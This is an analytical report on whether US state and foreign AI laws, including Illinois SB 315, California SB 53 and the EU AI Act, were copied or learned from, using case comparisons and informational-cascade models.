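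The audit is the most important addition. Each large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company and give the auditor access to whatever it reasonably needs. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describes any significant departures and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that New York already required a single audit, but Latham & Watkins finds no audit requirement in New York's law.

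### The origin of the audit rule

SB 53 relies on companies' reports about themselves, which Illinois legislators had some reason to distrust. Moses (2026) argues in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that such reports consistently underestimate threats and omit important information, including about AI systems that escape control. But Moses wrote this in November, four months after Pritzker signed the Illinois law, and was looking for ways to work on AI safety policy.

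The sponsors argued publicly from danger and federal inaction. Representative Daniel Didech spoke of a mass shooting inspired by AI and an attack on a water utility, and alluded to a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release publicly. Senator Mary Edly-Allen said that Illinois was not willing to wait for Congress. The incidents were evidence that a law might be necessary, but not that SB 53's disclosures had failed or that audits would do better. The California law had been in force for less than five months by the committee hearing on 20 May 2026.

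The idea of outside audits also predated any experience with SB 53. SB 1047 and early versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act had included outside audits or reviews. Illinois therefore adopted a provision that other legislatures had considered for two years but never enacted.

Advocates provide the most direct link between the bills. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists the Secure AI Project as one of the bill's three sponsoring organisations. According to Dougherty, the project's policy director, Scott Wisor, then helped shape the Illinois bill. The writer of the audit section is not named in published accounts, but the Secure AI Project had watched California drop its audits and was well placed to propose them again. It may have learned from the politics of the earlier bill that companies would accept the rest of the text.

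Support from AI companies helps explain why audits survived this time. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the bill, which passed the House unanimously and drew only five opposing votes in the Senate. Backing the whole bill does not show that either company asked for audits. In April, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told a Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could lead by advancing "aligned frameworks". Lawmakers estimated that the three states made up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Niedermeyer's argument was for uniformity, and it would apply equally well to a common rule that did nothing for safety.

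TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, opposed the audits. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told the May hearing that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. New York City had already faced a version of this problem with its bias audits. That experience was probably the most relevant evidence Illinois had, even though it came from a different kind of AI law, because it showed what can go wrong when a law relies on private auditors.

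| Weakness in New York City's audits | Rule in Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- |
| Employers largely decide whether the law covers their tools | Computing power and revenue determine which developers need an audit |
| The law does not specify what access auditors should have | Auditors get all materials they reasonably need |
| Auditors need not reach a conclusion | Auditors must report whether the developer has substantially complied |
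| Employers post audits on their own websites, and some have overwritten old ones | Developers keep reports for as long as they deploy a model, plus five years, and send redacted copies to two state offices |
| No minimum result | No outside safety standard that a model must meet |

Illinois avoided four of these five weaknesses, and several of its rules resemble recommendations by Gerchick and colleagues. These similarities would be strong evidence of learning if a drafter or witness had mentioned Local Law 144, but Dougherty's account of the debate includes no such mention. Other sources could also explain the similarities, since the thresholds came from California and rules on auditors' access and independence are common in financial auditing. Staff could have read the New York City studies without mentioning them, but the similarities alone do not show that they did.

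Wisor said that an auditor would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, even if the framework allowed something risky. This remaining weakness could matter most. For example, if a developer promises to run four tests before releasing a model and runs all four, the auditor can confirm that it kept its promise, even though a fifth test might have revealed a serious danger. As the next step, Wisor wanted outside evaluators to judge the risks themselves.

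### Other states and Congress

California did not immediately follow Illinois in requiring audits. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will certify organisations to review AI models. Developers can choose whether to hire one, and doing so may help them if they are later sued over harm. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029, with standards for independence and reporting. Moses notes that neither law requires developers to be audited.

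These laws address the shortage of recognised auditors that TechNet complained about, and the question of who checks the auditors, which Gerchick and colleagues raised about New York City. They could make a later audit requirement easier to enforce, but they were not a response to results from Illinois, where the first audits are more than a year away.

The frontier bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share the structure of the three state laws, but this similarity is not evidence that the bills' sponsors studied how any of those laws had worked. For most of 2026, they could have studied only California's record, which was short.

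So far, California's experience is mainly something its supporters want Congress to use. Newsom asked Congress and President Trump to adopt the state's November recommendations or treat them as a minimum. Ziosi and colleagues say SB 53 can provide "real-world evidence" for federal policy, and they identify gaps in incident reporting and independent evaluation that a federal law could avoid. A member of Congress would be learning from California if they proposed wider incident reporting because of the Hugging Face attack, but copying if they proposed the same 10²⁶ threshold and safety frameworks because three states already had them.

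Illinois's SB 315 lets developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's if the state's emergency agency decides that the two are substantially equivalent.

### The five tests

The table applies the tests to later hiring bills and to SB 315. California's revision of SB 53 appears only where it helps interpret the Illinois case.

| Test | Hiring bills after Local Law 144 | Illinois SB 315 after SB 53 |
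| --- | --- | --- |
| Was there outcome evidence in time? | Yes, from early 2024, mostly about compliance and enforcement | Very little from SB 53; more from New York City's audits |
| Did lawmakers cite it? | MultiState says they drew lessons, but quotes none of them | The sponsors' reported arguments cite AI incidents and federal inaction, not results from SB 53 |
| Did the text change where it pointed? | In a few bills; most kept the city's template | Audits address self-reporting, but the idea came before the evidence |
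| Did success and failure get different responses? | No clear sign; the city's law remained a template despite weak compliance | Too early to tell; California proposed wider reporting after its own law missed an attack |
| Who supplied the text? | Mainly the city's law, with some provisions from Illinois and Maryland | California's and New York's laws, with help from the Secure AI Project |

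## How far has the EU AI Act been copied?

Legislators outside the United States who wanted a broad AI law had one obvious model. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Council of the EU announced that it could "set a global standard", as Crum (2025) recalls in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. High-risk uses include hiring, credit, education and parts of policing, along with AI in products such as medical devices. Providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, must manage risks, document the system and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before they sell it. Deployers, who use these systems, have lighter duties, such as supervising them. Companies must disclose chatbots and AI-generated images. Most other AI faces no new rules. A separate part of the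 Act covers general-purpose models, which developers must document. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, they must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through the pull of the EU's market. In the de facto form, companies apply EU rules everywhere because that is simpler than running two versions of a product. In the de jure form, other governments enact similar laws, partly because those companies lobby for them. Crum calls the EU's data protection regulation the best-known digital example. Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide, and it inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil.

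Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, lists Bradford's five conditions:

- The EU market is large enough that companies want to sell there.
- The EU has the capacity to write and enforce the rules.
- The rules are strict enough that a company following them will usually satisfy other countries too.
- The target is inelastic, meaning that companies cannot escape the rules by moving and customers will not disappear because of them.
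- The product is non-divisible, meaning that it is impractical or too expensive to make a separate version for the EU.

AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Software for ranking job applicants is fairly easy to divide by market, because the company that sells it could switch off one feature for European customers. But a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a large model is unlikely to train a second one for Europe.

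None of Bradford's five conditions for the Brussels effect depends on whether the rules achieve their purpose. If the effect worked exactly as she describes, dozens of countries could adopt the EU's approach without anyone checking its results.

### Five national laws and bills

Journalists and lawyers often group AI laws by their general approach. For example, Eichen, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, describes the Korean law as following the EU's and Colorado's. The table instead compares what the laws contain.

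| Country | Status | Shared with the EU Act | Main differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Passed December 2024; in force since 22 January 2026, with a one-year grace period for most investigations and fines | A list of sensitive uses; risk management, human oversight and documentation | No banned uses; no separate duties for deployers; very low fines; support for industry |
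| Brazil, bill 2338 | Passed by the Senate in December 2024; before the lower house in spring 2026 | Banned and high-risk tiers | More emphasis on individual rights |
| Canada, Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Lapsed on 6 January 2025 | Special duties for the riskiest systems | Called them "high-impact" and left the details to later regulations |
| Vietnam, AI law | Passed 10 December 2025; in force since 1 March 2026 | Duties that rise with risk | Three tiers: high, medium and low |
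| Japan, AI promotion act | Passed and in force since 2025 | Almost nothing specific | Government guidance and cooperation, without penalties |

#### South Korea

South Korea has the closest thing to an EU-style law in force outside Europe. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how it came about. Park is a law professor in Seoul who advised the science ministry against the EU's approach in 2021 and later worked with the presidential council that criticised the Act. The account is well informed, but it comes from someone whose original advice was not followed.

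The Korean Act covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as hiring, loans, medical devices, school assessment and biometric evidence in criminal investigations. The EU Act also classifies most of these as high-risk. Companies must set up a risk management plan, explain results where technically feasible, arrange human oversight and keep records.

South Korea's legislature left out the EU's bans. It also replaced the separate roles of provider and deployer with a single category of "AI business operator". The highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, compared with €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover in the EU. Companies need only "endeavor" to assess a high-impact system's effect on people's rights.

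The ministry then narrowed the Act through its guidelines. Suppose a developer builds a hiring tool, a reseller supplies it to a bank, and the bank uses it to reject an applicant. In the EU, the developer and the bank would both have duties meant to protect the applicant. Under the ministry's reading, the developer and the reseller have duties to the bank, which counts as a protected "user". That reading leaves the applicant mostly unprotected by the Act, although the guidelines recommend considering people in that position.

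For most of the listed uses, the guidelines also cover only systems that operate without close human involvement. The ministry said that few existing systems qualify, apart from highly automated self-driving cars. Comparing the two laws' lists would therefore greatly overstate how similar the laws are in practice.

Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano argue in *Korea's New AI Law* that the Korean law's similarities to the EU AI Act are superficial and that it has more in common with American executive orders that promote AI. Park thinks Korea's legislature modelled the law on the EU's but made it less strict. These views are compatible because Korea took much of the EU law's structure but few of its strongest obligations.

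Park attributes the choice of an EU-style law to politics inside Korea. The science ministry wanted authority over a technology that affects every industry, and it wanted a law quickly. Civil society groups campaigned for EU-style rules, including bans, and officials informally implied that they had needed some regulation in the bill to win those groups over. Publicly, the ministry described the law as balancing regulation with support for industry. In December 2024, the chair of the committee that reviewed the bill said the legislature should pass it first and fix any unfinished parts later.

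None of these reasons refers to results from Europe. There were no results yet, because the Korean legislature voted on 26 December 2024, more than five weeks before the EU's first bans took effect.

Korea's safety rules for the largest models also draw partly on California's SB 1047, according to Park. They use the same threshold as the bill, 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU's. Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 three months before the Korean vote.

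Korean officials have since started to correct their law. The presidential council told the ministry to make "affected persons" the people the Act protects and to divide duties more clearly between developers, distributors and deployers. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that the national AI strategy committee decided in November 2026 to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. Ten days later, a lawyer, Kang Ji-won, said it was still unclear which companies had which duties, according to *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026). Part of the confusion comes from the decision to adopt the EU's high-risk duties without its division of roles.

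#### Brazil, Canada, Vietnam and Japan

Brazil's bill is closer in structure to the EU Act, sorting AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk. Almada describes its framework as inspired by the EU Act, with an attempt to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights. Anda Bologa, writing for the policy institute CEPA, says industry opposition has already weakened some of the bill's high-risk provisions. If Brazil passes the bill in its current form, it will be the clearest case of a large country choosing to adopt the EU's risk tiers.

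Canada's government introduced its AI bill in June 2022, two years before the EU finished its Act, so the bill's drafters could have used only the proposed version. The government said in 2023 that it had designed the bill to align with the draft EU Act, the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It said it wanted the bill to be compatible with other countries' rules. That is a sensible goal for a trading nation, but it is not evidence that those rules work.

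The Canadian bill died when Parliament was prorogued, but Park says that Korea took the term "high-impact AI" from it. Researchers would miss this link if they looked only for EU influence or counted only enacted laws.

In June 2025 Vietnam passed a digital technology act that included rules on AI. Six months later, before the act had taken effect, it replaced those rules with a separate AI law. Officials could not have learned from how the earlier rules worked in practice, though they could have found problems in the text.

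Japan, by contrast, chose to promote AI and rely on guidance, even though it faced the same technology, sells into the European market and had the EU's text to read. Even a wealthy democracy with close ties to Europe did not have to follow the EU's approach.

### Colorado's vocabulary

Colorado's 2024 AI act, which the state replaced before it took effect, looks partly adapted from the EU's. It used the EU's term "high-risk" and, like the EU act, divided duties between makers and users of AI. Its sponsor acknowledged the EU's influence, but many of its provisions could have come from other sources.

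Colorado's terms "developer" and "deployer" match an earlier California bill better than they match the EU Act. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill on automated decisions, AB 331, used both terms in January 2023. At that time, the European Commission's draft still called an organisation that used an AI system its "user", and the European Parliament did not propose "deployer" until later that year. The EU Act also calls the company that supplies a system a "provider", not a "developer".

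AB 331 contained two other phrases that became central to Colorado's act, "algorithmic discrimination" and "consequential decision". The first comes from American civil-rights law, which already prohibits some practices that disadvantage protected groups unintentionally. Colorado's duty of "reasonable care" comes from the American law of negligence. The EU Act treats a high-risk AI system more like a machine or a toy, which the manufacturer must check against technical requirements before selling.

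This difference affects what a company has to do. An EU provider of a hiring tool has to complete a conformity assessment and register the tool in a public database. Colorado required neither and relied on the duty of care instead. The EU Act also covers dangers to health and safety that Colorado's act did not mention.

A text comparison would probably flag the two laws' definitions of an AI system as similar. Both resemble a definition that the OECD revised in November 2023. Almada notes that the EU Act incorporated the OECD's definition. The table compares the main parts. The Korean wording comes from CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

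| Part of the definition | OECD | EU Act | Colorado, 2024 | South Korea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-based system | Yes | Yes | Yes | "AI-based" |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Yes | Yes | Yes | "A given objective" |
| Infers outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outputs can affect physical or virtual environments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
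| Varying autonomy and adaptiveness | In a second sentence | In the same sentence | No | In the same sentence |

Colorado's definition contains everything in the first sentence of the OECD's definition and nothing from the second. The drafters may have copied only the OECD's first sentence, but they could also have started from the EU's version and cut a clause, or taken the definition from another American bill. The wording doesn't show which they did, so the shared definition is weak evidence that Colorado copied the EU.

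Under Colorado's act, companies could defend themselves partly by following NIST's risk framework or a comparable international standard. Similarly, EU regulators presume that a provider complies if it follows approved European standards. Both laws give companies a reason to follow technical standards, but they rely on different documents.

### Safety frameworks in California and the EU

California's SB 53 resembles a different part of the EU's rules, the code of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. One chapter covers safety and security for models with systemic risk.

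| | EU code, safety chapter | California SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | Voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding | Binding |
| Models covered | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety framework | Developers send it to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary if needed | Large developers publish it |
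| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | Developers describe any use of outside assessors |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

California's law and the EU code both call for developers to write down how they will identify dangerous capabilities and what they will do about them. The law is stricter than the code about publication but less strict about outside evaluation. Almost all the numbers in the two documents differ, which suggests that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, did not copy the code.

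The timing also makes direct copying of the final code unlikely. Wiener added SB 53's duty to publish safety frameworks in early July 2025, within days of the code's publication. Drafts of the code had been public since November 2024, so California's drafters could have read those. But the companies' own practices are a more obvious source for both texts. Several developers had published safety frameworks by early 2024, and at a summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies promised to publish them.

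Companies still benefit from the resemblance because they can use much of the same material for both regulators. Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have voluntarily aligned with parts of the code to keep their access to the European market. This voluntary alignment is closer to the de facto Brussels effect than to one legislature copying another.

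### Disagreement about the Act's influence

Bologa argues that few countries have copied the Act. Her study found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, while Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Japan preferred lighter rules. She blames the Act's complexity and the cost of assessing systems before sale. Her count was too high even when she published it, because she treated Canada's bill as pending although it had already lapsed.

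Her count also depends on how similar a law must be to the EU's. Park lists Peru, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Vietnam and South Korea as countries that have passed or are considering laws that apply one set of AI rules across many sectors. Few of these would count under a stricter test, such as one that required banned uses, duties for high-risk systems before sale, and large fines. Peru passed its first AI law in July 2023, before the EU had agreed on its own.

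Norway is putting the EU Act into its domestic law, but this is a poor example of voluntary copying because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, which gives it access to the EU's single market in return for adopting many of the market's rules. Switzerland, which is not a member, rejected the Act's approach in favour of specific changes to existing laws.

Almada expects the Act to have some influence, but less than the data protection regulation had. The EU can influence foreign rules through several channels besides the market. The Act applies directly to companies abroad if people use their systems' output in the EU. EU officials can also train foreign regulators and argue for their approach in treaty negotiations, as they did in the Council of Europe's talks on an AI convention. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* also distinguishes direct application abroad from imitation by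 foreign legislatures, and gives Chile as an example of imitation. The distinction matters because a Korean company's compliance with the Act to sell in Germany is not evidence of why Korea passed a law.

Several obstacles weaken these channels. Some governments lack the technical staff to run a system like the EU's, and others want to show that they can make their own rules. Companies that find the EU's rules too burdensome may lobby against similar ones at home. In a later chapter, *The EU AI Act in a global perspective*, Almada (2026) argues that for most countries, copying the Act may be neither necessary nor sufficient to deal with local problems.

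Crum summarises a more basic objection from Almada and Anca Radu, that the EU tried to protect fundamental rights with a law designed for product safety. Testing in advance whether a welfare agency's software will treat someone unfairly is much harder than testing how often a brake fails. The EU had a legal reason for this design, because its powers over the single market are broader than its powers over fundamental rights. Most national legislatures have no such limit, so a country that copied the Act could adopt a design shaped by a constraint it doesn't have.

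Crum proposes understanding the Act as experimentalist governance instead. The political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed this idea for situations where several governments face the same problem and none knows the best solution. Each tries its own approach, watches the others and adopts what seems to work. Crum thinks this idea suits AI better than the Brussels effect does, because the risks are uncertain and the Act leaves many details open to revision.

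This is close to what this report calls learning, and it would be a good way to regulate a new technology. So far, only half of it has happened. Governments have been selective, since Korea dropped the bans and Brazil put more weight on rights. But they made these choices before the EU had results to compare, so they were acting on domestic politics and judgements about the text. In 2025, Crum was assessing the Act's likely influence on others and did not claim to have measured it.

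### Companies that cite the Act

The most quoted evidence for the de facto Brussels effect is that 47 percent of the companies citing the Act are headquartered outside the EU. The figure comes from a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of either 2,973 companies, according to Hajdari, or 2,972, according to Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026).

It is easy to read this as meaning that nearly half of foreign companies follow the Act. The 47 percent is a share of the companies that cite it, and very few companies do. Only 13 percent of the sample said they followed any formal AI framework, and 53 percent of those cited the Act. The number of citing companies outside the EU is therefore roughly:

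2,972 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96

At least 2,296 companies in the sample were outside the EU. That count leaves out all 676 companies in the "Europe" category, which excludes Britain but may include some Swiss and Norwegian companies. Dividing 96 by 2,296 gives about 4 percent. By the same method, at least 16 percent of EU companies cited the Act.

Companies outside the EU were much less likely to cite the Act than those inside it. They made up about 77 percent of the sample but only 47 percent of the companies that cited the Act. One page of the report gives the share of companies with a framework as 28.7 percent instead of 13, which conflicts with its statement that nearly nine in ten have none. Even with the higher number, only about 9 percent of companies outside the EU would have cited the Act.

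Hajdari reports a "citation rate" of roughly 28 percent for Asian firms, but this appears to be Asia's share of the foreign companies that cite the Act. That would be about 27 firms out of 1,279, or 2 percent.

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO used a language model to search companies' public documents for explicit statements, and analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample. This search can't show whether companies follow the Act, because a company could mention it in its annual report and change nothing, or follow it closely without saying so. Some of the foreign companies have to follow the Act because they sell AI in the EU.

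Among foreign companies, the Act's influence seems strongest in information technology firms, which made up nearly 40 percent of those citing it, and in American companies, which made up 35 percent. About one in five American IT firms in the sample mentioned it. Bradford's theory would predict this pattern, because these companies have the most to lose from exclusion from the European market. They could later lobby their own governments for similar laws, but the figures do not show that they have.

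### The postponement

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would amend the Act to simplify it and delay its duties for high-risk AI. The final version came into force in July 2026, days before most of those duties were due to start. It postponed them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Governments that have already copied the EU's high-risk rules therefore did so before those rules applied to any company.

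The Commission's practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies were supposed to use to show compliance were late. It also faced political pressure. In a 2024 report, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had blamed complicated digital rules for harming European competitiveness, and the Trump administration had attacked the EU's approach as excessive.

Other governments could have learned from the practical problem. A country with a similar law might decide to finish its standards before setting a start date. Like Colorado's discovery of what its act would cost state agencies, that lesson would be about how to prepare for a law, not whether high-risk duties protect anyone.

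There is little sign that governments reacted to the delay in this way. In April 2025, a Korean legislator proposed postponing most of Korea's law by three years, and Colorado postponed its act that August. Both moves came before the Commission's proposal. Vietnam passed its AI law three weeks after the proposal and brought it into force on schedule.

The wider political change did influence Korea, according to Park. As the United States and the EU moved towards lighter rules, critics warned that enforcing Korea's AI law early would leave the country out of step with others. This was political learning mixed with concern about competition. Korea's ministry published draft rules narrowing the law in September 2025, two months before the European Commission proposed its own changes to the EU Act. Korea and the EU were probably responding to many of the same pressures.

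Korea also repeated the EU's mistake of finalising its rules late. It issued the decree that filled in the Act's details on 21 January 2026, one day before the Act took effect, and published the guidelines the next day. The presidential council acknowledged that developers should have had more time to prepare. It had considered a delay, but settled for amending the law afterwards because a delay would have required consulting the legislature.

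## If laws are copied, what do many adoptions tell us?

California, New York and Illinois appear to agree on how to regulate frontier AI. The think tank CSIS compared nine frontier AI frameworks, including state bills, the EU code and a proposal by Anthropic. It described the four measures common to all nine, such as risk assessments and published safety frameworks, as an emerging global baseline. This agreement is good evidence for the measures if each framework's drafters chose them independently, but if most drafters followed the first one or two frameworks, it may reflect only one or two independent judgements.

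Suppose a law is equally likely to be good or bad. Each state studies it and reaches the right verdict two times in three. A good law then gets a favourable verdict with probability 2/3 and a bad law with probability 1/3, so each favourable verdict doubles the odds that the law is good. If ten states judge separately and all approve, the odds are:

2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1

Rejections count as much as adoptions. If 18 states judged separately, and ten passed the law while eight turned it down, the rejections would cancel eight of the adoptions, leaving odds of only 2², or 4 to 1. Someone who saw only a list of the ten adopters would miss the eight rejections.

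### How a cascade works

States that vote in turn and watch each other can provide much weaker evidence. In an informational cascade, it makes sense for each decision-maker to follow the earlier ones whatever its own information suggests. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the standard model, and the economist Abhijit Banerjee published a similar one the same year. Applied to states, the model assumes they all want the same thing. In this example, each state has a private signal about the law that is right two times in three. Each state also sees how earlier states voted but not why, and tosses a coin if it is undecided.

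The first state follows its own signal. If it adopts the law, every other state can work out that the first state's signal was favourable, which makes the odds 2 to 1.

The second state also adopts if its signal is favourable. If its signal is unfavourable, the two signals cancel out and it tosses a coin. A second adoption is therefore ambiguous, because it could be the result of a coin toss. The chance that the first two states both adopt is:

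- for a good law, (2/3 × 2/3) + (2/3 × 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9
- for a bad law, (1/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9

After two adoptions, the odds that the law is good are 5 to 2, a probability of 71 percent.

If the third state's signal is unfavourable, the odds halve to 1.25 to 1. They still favour the law, so the state adopts it. It would also have adopted the law after a favourable signal, so other states can't tell from its vote which signal it received. The fourth state is therefore in the same position as the third was, and the odds are still 2.5 to 1 after ten adoptions.

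Cascades can also form against a law, and they can be wrong. For a good law, the first two states both adopt with probability 5/9 and both reject with probability 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree, their votes cancel out, and the third state starts again from even odds. The chance that the states eventually settle on rejecting a good law is:

(2/9) ÷ (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29 percent

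When states copy earlier adopters, a bad law can spread to every later state. One state judging alone would be wrong a third of the time, and a long line of copying states would do barely better. If ten states pooled their evidence before deciding, they would be right about 86 percent of the time.

Each state in the model acts sensibly. The third state is more likely to be right if it follows the first two than if it relies only on its own information. But later states are worse off, because they never learn what the third one knew.

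A well-informed leader can start a cascade even sooner. If the first state's signal is right three times in four, its adoption makes the odds 3 to 1. An unfavourable but less reliable signal in the second state lowers them only to 1.5 to 1, so that state still adopts. If New York and Illinois deferred to California because of its staff and its expert report, the three laws together are no stronger evidence than California's own judgement.

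The same caution applies to ideas that states have dropped. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, required a way to shut models down. According to CSIS, none of the newer frontier bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan included that requirement. No state had tried it, so its absence from four states' bills doesn't show that it fails.

### How well the model fits legislatures

Legislatures act in turn, and they can see how another state voted more easily than what persuaded it. But legislators also hear testimony and can call a bill's sponsor in another state. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if people can see each other's information as well as their actions, enough contrary evidence will eventually change their behaviour. Testimony helps less if it keeps coming from the same people, because a trade group that makes the same argument in ten capitals adds no new information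 after the first.

States also have different aims. If a legislature would pass almost any AI regulation, or oppose any, we learn little about a law's quality from its vote. We learn more from an unexpected vote. All three states with frontier laws are under Democratic control, so adoption by a Republican state would be better evidence than adoption by a fourth Democratic one.

A legislature can amend a bill as well as pass or reject it. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result that behaviour generally converges on the right choice when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, because small adjustments reveal what each person knows. When Illinois added audits, it revealed something about its view of company self-reporting. A state that copies another's text word for word doesn't pass on information in this way.

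Legislatures can also change their minds, while each state in the basic model decides once. Even a little new public information can end a cascade. Suppose 40 states have adopted a law, and then an unfavourable evaluation appears that is only as reliable as one state's private signal. The odds in the law's favour fall from 2.5:1 to 1.25:1. The next state's decision then depends on its own signal again. It adopts the law if the signal is favourable and rejects it if the signal is unfavourable, because an unfavourable signal lowers the odds to 0.625:1.

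In one of Bikhchandani and colleagues' examples, 1,000 people decided in turn, each with a signal that was right 75 percent of the time. The chance of reaching the correct cascade was 81 percent without public information, 86 percent with an average of one public release, and 98 percent with ten. One careful evaluation of California's law could therefore help other states more than another dozen adoptions would.

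That would be less true if states match each other's laws because uniformity is convenient. Each adoption would then make it more inconvenient to have a different law, so states would become less likely to drop the shared rule as it spread. A bad evaluation might convince legislators that the rule was poor without persuading any of them to be the first to abandon it.

### Waiting for others to experiment

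The cascade model fixes the order of decisions, but real states can wait. They have a reason to, because the first state to try a policy takes the risk of failure while every other state can see the result. *Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman, 1980) describes how this free-riding discourages politicians who want to be re-elected from trying new policies.

Callander and Harstad (2015), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, modelled the problem with two states. Suppose an experiment costs $40 million and has an even chance of producing a policy worth $100 million to each state that uses it. A state on its own should try it, because the expected benefit is $50 million. If its neighbour is already experimenting, a second attempt helps only when it succeeds and the neighbour's fails, which happens a quarter of the time. The state's expected benefit falls to $25 million, less than the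 cost, so it waits. But the neighbour could also use the policy, so the second attempt is worth $50 million to the two states together, more than it costs.

Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, found that states are more tempted to wait for others to try a policy when what works in one state is likely to work in another. Frontier AI laws are an extreme case because they regulate the same few companies. But seeing others act can also encourage a government to act. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, found that countries' efforts to cut emissions tend to rise together, and suggests that countries learn about the value of a green economy from each other's efforts.

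Callander and Harstad found another problem with free-riding. States in their model choose policies that suit their neighbours less well, even when this leaves them somewhat worse off themselves, so that the neighbours have to run their own experiments. A central government can reduce this problem if it will later impose one state's policy on everyone, because states then compete to have their policy chosen. This gives them a reason to experiment and to pick a policy that others could accept.

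This is an argument for one kind of federal preemption. Congress could encourage experiments if states expected it to adopt the best state law, as Newsom wants it to do with California's. The ten-year moratorium that the House passed in 2025 offered no such incentive, because it would have stopped states from enforcing their laws, and Congress would not have adopted any of them. Illinois has tried to protect its own experiment. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, developers can follow a federal standard instead of the Illinois law only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous.

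The frontier laws fit the free-riding models poorly. A state wanting to benefit from California's experiment would have waited for the results, but New York and Illinois did not. The states' laws also became more alike, whereas in the models, states left to themselves move apart. The most likely reason is that a law requiring what companies already do elsewhere is easy to pass but hardly an experiment, since nobody learns much from it.

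CSIS is more positive and calls the states "laboratories of democracy" because stricter frontier bills failed while modest ones became law. But no company ever has to follow a failed bill, so it tests only whether a legislature and governor will accept a rule.

#### Why independent choices can look like diffusion

In the model by Volden and colleagues, ideology helps explain why independent choices look so much like diffusion. A very liberal state adopts a liberal policy regardless of how well it works, while a moderate state might try the policy and return to its old one if it fails. When states can watch each other, fewer moderates are willing to try the policy first.

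Suppose 12 moderate states each try the policy without looking at any other state. All 12 keep it if it works everywhere and drop it if it fails everywhere. A researcher would see politically similar states adopting the same policy, with successful policies lasting and failures disappearing. States that learned from one another would produce much the same pattern.

The 12 states provide 12 separate tests of the policy if each kept it because of its own results, but perhaps only two if ten of them copied the first two. If a policy fails in one state and another state then rejects it without having tried it, that is clearer evidence of learning than a state repealing its own law.

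### The case for copying

Copying can still be the right choice. A legislature with a short session and few staff can use definitions that a better-staffed one has already debated. When laws match, companies can prepare one safety framework for several states. An Illinois judge deciding what counts as a catastrophic risk could use the reasoning in a California ruling, though it isn't binding in Illinois, because the two states' definitions are almost the same. MultiState (2025) suggested that aligned laws in California and New York might also be stronger against federal preemption.

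A shared standard can burden companies that had no part in shaping it. Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, warns in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that rules designed around the largest models also affect the small companies that build on them.

Most of these are reasons to copy a law instead of writing a different one. They are weaker reasons to pass a law at all. If a state enacts SB 53 word for word, it spends less time drafting than if it wrote its own law, but more than if it passed none. Companies face one standard, but they would have without the new law too. The state's courts can use California's rulings, but they only need them because the state now has a law to interpret.

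Residents of that state would also gain little information. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that one state's disclosure rules can have national effects, because anyone can read what companies publish.

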